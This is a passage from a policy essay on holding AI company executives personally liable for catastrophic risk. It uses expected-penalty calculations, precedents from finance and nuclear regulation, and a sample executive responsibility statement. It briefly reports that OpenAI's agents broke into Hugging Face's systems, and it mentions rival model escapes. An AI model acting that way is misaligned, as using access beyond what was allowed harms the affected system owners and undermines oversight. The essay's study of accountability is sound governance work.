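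Other penalties cost more. The value of the prison sentence in the table is what she would pay to avoid it.

| Penalty | Cost to her | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Chance at which it cancels a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | None |
| Ten-year ban from the industry | $100 million in lost pay | $1 million | $10 million | 50% |
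| Loss of deferred shares | $200 million | $2 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Five years in prison | $1 billion | $10 million | $100 million | 5% |

Prison may deter people less than its severity suggests, because prosecutors need stronger proof to send someone there, which makes a prison sentence less likely. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment.

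The $50 million overstates her temptation to skip the review, because she could finish it and still launch on time. If finishing the review creates a 10% chance of missing the launch date, skipping it gains her $5 million on average. A 2.5% chance of losing her deferred shares would cancel that gain. The company could also remove most of the temptation, without a regulator, by withholding the launch bonus until the review is complete.

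The calculation assumes that the executive cares mainly about money. One who believes her model will cure diseases, or that a reckless rival will win if she waits, may be harder to deter.

### Why penalties after a catastrophe come too late

Suppose that the executive's decision to skip the review raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000, and that after a catastrophe the courts would certainly take her entire fortune of $1 billion. The extra risk is 0.00008, so her expected loss rises by $80,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, and society values preventing each death at $10 million, the expected harm to everyone else rises by $800 million, which is 10,000 times the increase in her own expected loss.

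The executive may not believe those odds. If she thinks skipping the review adds only a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe, the threat to her $1 billion fortune amounts to an expected loss of $1. A penalty for skipping the review doesn't depend on her opinion of the danger. This matters because the forecasting studies found that well-informed people's estimates of the danger can differ more than a hundredfold.

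In the worst case, no court would survive to punish the accountable executive, who would presumably be dead too. The threat of a lawsuit won't make her careful if the risk of her own death hasn't.

Similarly, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it gets, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out. The article proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that a company whose system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe would also pay for that larger risk. The company would then be penalized while it can still pay, but only if a victim is willing to sue. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes this as a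 rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

A proposal in Lawfare would make all frontier developers jointly liable for damages that one of them could not pay. This would give each developer a financial reason to monitor the others before any harm occurred. But their combined wealth would still limit how much they could pay.

### Punishing the breach

A regulator could instead punish an executive for skipping a review, continuing after a risk estimate exceeds the limit, or misreporting the estimate. These breaches leave evidence in company records, so the chance of detection can be much higher than the chance of a catastrophe. If inspectors checked one launch in four, and an executive caught skipping the review lost $30 million in deferred shares, her expected penalty would be $7.5 million, more than the $5 million she stood to gain.

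A skipped review is the easiest breach to prove because an inspector can compare dates. Misreporting is the hardest, since nobody knows the true risk and an executive can prefer a lower estimate in good faith. The law could require executives to pass on every assessor's original estimate, and punish them for altering or withholding one, so that nobody would have to prove which estimate was right.

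Workplace safety research provides good evidence that looking for breaches before harm occurs prevents some of it. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied inspections that California's safety agency assigned at random. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% more than at similar workplaces the agency had not chosen, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than almost anything from banking, but the agency fines companies, not executives.

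Executives seldom face such penalties until people have died. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A jury convicted the chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break mine safety rules, a charge that did not require proof that he had caused the explosion. The judge gave him the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The fine equaled about five days of his pay from the year before the explosion, when the company paid him almost $18 million.

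### Signatures and inspections

The best-known law on personal certification is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify the company's accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful.

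Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly manipulated their accounting assumptions from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, then did so less. But after the Act, companies increasingly changed their actual business to improve reported profits, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act included many other reforms and followed scandals that had frightened executives anyway, so requiring executives to certify their accounts may not have caused either change. Still, AI executives who had to certify risk estimates might respond similarly, by no longer adjusting the numbers but ordering fewer of the tests that could raise them.

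The criminal penalties have also proved hard to use. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts in 2005.

Misreporting at one US nuclear plant came to light when its reactor was close to an accident. In 2001 the US nuclear regulator wanted to inspect the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for cracks. Its owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the regulator to wait until February 2002, partly by describing its past inspections as more thorough than they were. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine and another $28 million to settle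 a criminal case. Juries convicted an engineer and an engineering manager of concealing information from the regulator, but neither went to prison. Prosecutors did not charge any senior executives.

### A statement of responsibilities for an AI executive

To hold the right person accountable for a decision, a company would have to decide in advance who that was. In the sample risk appetite statement, the board accepted a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of a catastrophe from misalignment. The company might allocate half of that risk to a hypothetical chief research officer and reserve the rest for released models.

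> Ruth Calder, chief research officer, reports to the chief executive. She is responsible for keeping the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment in training and internal use below 1 in 400,000 a year. She decides whether a training run starts or continues and whether staff may use a new model, and she can stop either without anyone's permission. She may not approve a run before its safety review is complete, or restart one after a red trigger without outside approval. She must send the board and the regulator every assessor's original estimate, including those she disputes, and must tell them of a red trigger within 24 hours. She may delegate work but must oversee it. If the chief executive overrules her, he must record his reasons and answer for the decision himself. The chief product officer answers for release to customers, and the chief risk officer answers for independent checks of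 Calder's estimates.

Calder is the named executive because she runs the research that creates the risk. A company might prefer to name its head of safety, who could then take the blame for launches that someone else approved. The clause on overruling is also meant to hold the person who decides accountable, since without it the chief executive could make the decision and leave Calder's name on it.

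A company could publish such a document without waiting for a law. The FCA did something similar when it applied the principles of the SM&CR to its own senior staff, after a parliamentary committee recommended that it publish a map of who was responsible for what. But if the statement were voluntary, only the company could penalise Calder, and it would have little reason to if her breach had made it money.

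### Reasonable steps without an accepted practice

The SM&CR's test would compare Calder with a competent person in her job, but only a handful of people have ever held a similar job. If all of them skip the same precaution, she could argue that skipping it is normal.

American courts have rejected this argument in other industries. In a 1932 case, tugboats lost two barges of coal in a storm. Working radios would have let the crews hear the forecast, but most tug owners did not supply them. The court held the owners responsible anyway, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains.

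An AI developer can make the same comparison. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people, which is ten expected deaths a year. If better monitoring would halve that risk, it would save five expected lives a year, worth $50 million at $10 million each. A competent executive would buy it for $10 million a year even if no rival had. The risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so the comparison can't settle every case, but it would help with decisions about cheap precautions against large risks.

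Other steps don't need an estimate. Calder should read the whole range of estimates, ask why a planned test did not happen, and have people outside the project attack the safeguards. When a rival reports an escape, she should check her own systems for the same fault. If she overrules a warning, she should write down why.

Personal fault would still be hard to judge in some cases. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a bank manager who approves an AI tool that cuts the time for customers' cases from a month to two days. Experts have warned him that unavoidable limits in the technology may make the tool behave unexpectedly, and he adds imperfect safeguards. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The law firm thinks there are strong arguments that he is not personally at fault, though it calls the question arguable.

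His best defence is that the bank can compensate the 5%. Calder would not have that defence if a known flaw in her safeguards led to irreversible harm, so she would be expected to do more about the flaw, such as cutting off the model's internet access until it was fixed.

### How British finance deals with AI

Banks and insurers in the UK already have named people who answer for AI. David Geale of the FCA told MPs that "somebody is on the hook" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) reports that the FCA and PRA considered adding a separate responsibility for AI to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), but most feedback opposed it. The senior manager in charge of an area therefore answers for the AI used there. For example, the head of retail lending answers for a model that decides who gets a loan.

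That person may not understand the system. In the same session, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England cited a survey in which only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used. In January 2026 the Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on an AI system. The Committee had heard that fear of personal liability might be discouraging some firms from using AI at all.

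The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) examined how well the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) would work as AI systems act more independently. It used a five-level scale, which Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) describe in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. The review found that the SM&CR works well at the first three levels, where AI assists a person, works alongside one, or leads under a person's guidance. At the fourth level, AI prepares decisions and a person signs off the key steps; at the fifth, AI acts and a person watches. At these two levels, it may be hard to tell which manager is actually responsible, or that manager may find it hard to show "meaningful human control". The review asked for clearer guidance on the reasonable steps expected of managers but did not recommend a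 new senior role.

On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in areas including governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A month later the lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

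The decision not to create an AI role makes sense for a bank, where AI is one tool among many and a separate head of AI would give everyone else an excuse not to take responsibility for it. The same reasoning supports naming Calder instead of a head of safety. But the FCA's way of checking on managers would work badly for AI developers. Geale said his staff could not spot a rogue piece of data themselves. They look at results such as customer complaints and expect the firm to correct the cause. This works for banks because they make enough small mistakes to learn from, but the first bad result from an AI developer's model could be catastrophic.

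### Who wants executives to be liable?

Most prominent proposals would make AI companies liable and say little about the people who run them. An exception is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Developers would have to pay for any catastrophe their models caused, such as one that killed 100 people, no matter how careful they had been. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority", which could cover a chief executive. It exempts board members without such authority and passive investors.

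This would put the chief executive in much the same position as the New England bankers who lost their own money when their banks failed, and those bankers took fewer risks. But they had reason to worry because bank failures were fairly common, and an executive who considers a catastrophe almost impossible doesn't have that reason.

Slabe proposes a "failure to prevent" offence for companies, like the one under discussion in Australia. His offence would cover systems that a company uses only internally, and the company would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable, much as Britain once planned to require of senior bankers. He opposes convicting a company that did everything right, because this would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and could deter useful work.

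He also cites two American cases in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their staff. In the second, from 1975, rats had infested a warehouse belonging to the supermarket chain Acme Markets. The court held that the company's president, John Park, who was fined $250, could be guilty without having taken part in the violation, unless he had been powerless to prevent it.

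Penalties for officers can be far heavier. Slabe helped introduce Australian workplace manslaughter laws that allow up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death. The first conviction under the law in Victoria, in 2024, was of a company whose director admitted a lesser offence and received a community sentence.

Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to protect developers from lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A developer would qualify only if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would encourage disclosure, but it would also protect developers that had been careless but not reckless.

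### Scapegoats, paperwork and deliberate ignorance

Critics of personal liability can point to Davis-Besse, where the people convicted worked well below the top of the company. An AI company might similarly blame a safety researcher who had warned against a launch and had no power to stop it. The SM&CR reduces this danger by requiring banks to name the most senior person in each area, and the defence in Park's case would protect anyone who was truly powerless. Neither would help if a company gave its safety chief a veto on paper and made clear that using it would end their career. Investigators would need to check how often the safety chief had used the veto and what happened afterwards.

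Defensive paperwork is harder to avoid, since bankers complain about it more than anything else. AI developers would at least start with a short list of records they need for safety anyway, such as the assessors' estimates. The more serious risk is that lawyers will advise staff not to put their doubts in writing. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by waiving penalties for executives who report a breach before anyone else finds it, following the example of aviation regulators, who are lenient towards pilots who report their own mistakes.

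If Calder is liable only for dangers she knew about, she has a reason to cancel a test that might find one. The British standard also covers dangers a manager should have known about, and her statement requires the review, so cancelling it would itself be a breach. But this works only for tests that somebody has thought to require. She could still avoid ordering a new kind of test, and an inspector might never learn that anyone had suggested it.

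### Insurance, founders and rivals

A penalty does little if somebody else pays it. The FCA bars employers and insurers from paying a manager's fine, although insurance can cover legal fees. American companies can usually reimburse officers who acted in good faith. The Future of Life Institute's bill cancels contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers, but does not stop the developer from covering its chief executive's liability. Even under a full ban on paying executives' penalties, a company could make up the loss with a larger bonus, so a regulator would also have to monitor pay.

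Founders are the hardest to deter with money. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its board could hardly withhold his pay or dismiss him against his will. A $200 million loss would be a thousandth of a $200 billion fortune. A ban or a prison sentence would matter more to him, but only a government can impose those.

The strength of the objection about rivals depends on what the duty requires. A company that has to finish a three-week review loses at most three weeks to a competitor that skips it. If the duty could stop a training run for a year, executives would have a much stronger case that it lets a less careful company take the lead. A country could apply the duty to every company that sells there, as the EU does with its AI Act, but it would struggle to punish an executive who never enters the country.

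Heavy personal liability could also change who takes the job. *ULC and AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that executives facing total ruin after a disaster might be relieved to let somebody else build the dangerous system. That would make the public safer only if whoever built it instead were equally afraid, because otherwise reckless executives would replace cautious ones.

The lack of a licensing regulator limits all of this, because nobody can vet Calder before she starts work or ban her from the industry afterwards. British regulators can fine a bank's senior manager for careless use of a model, but they can't fine the executive who approved the model at the company that built it. HM Treasury expected to decide in 2026 whether to designate any major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses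 to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Designation would let financial regulators oversee a provider's services to banks, but would not make its executives senior managers.

A legislature could start by requiring each developer to register one accountable executive for each major risk, without setting up a licensing system. It could make it an offence to skip a review or withhold an estimate, and let an existing prosecutor bring cases. British courts already disqualify company directors, so courts could also ban AI executives. However, a prosecutor without technical staff would find few breaches that companies did not report themselves. If the chance of detection were 1%, an executive who stood to lose $200 million in shares would face an expected loss of only $2 million.
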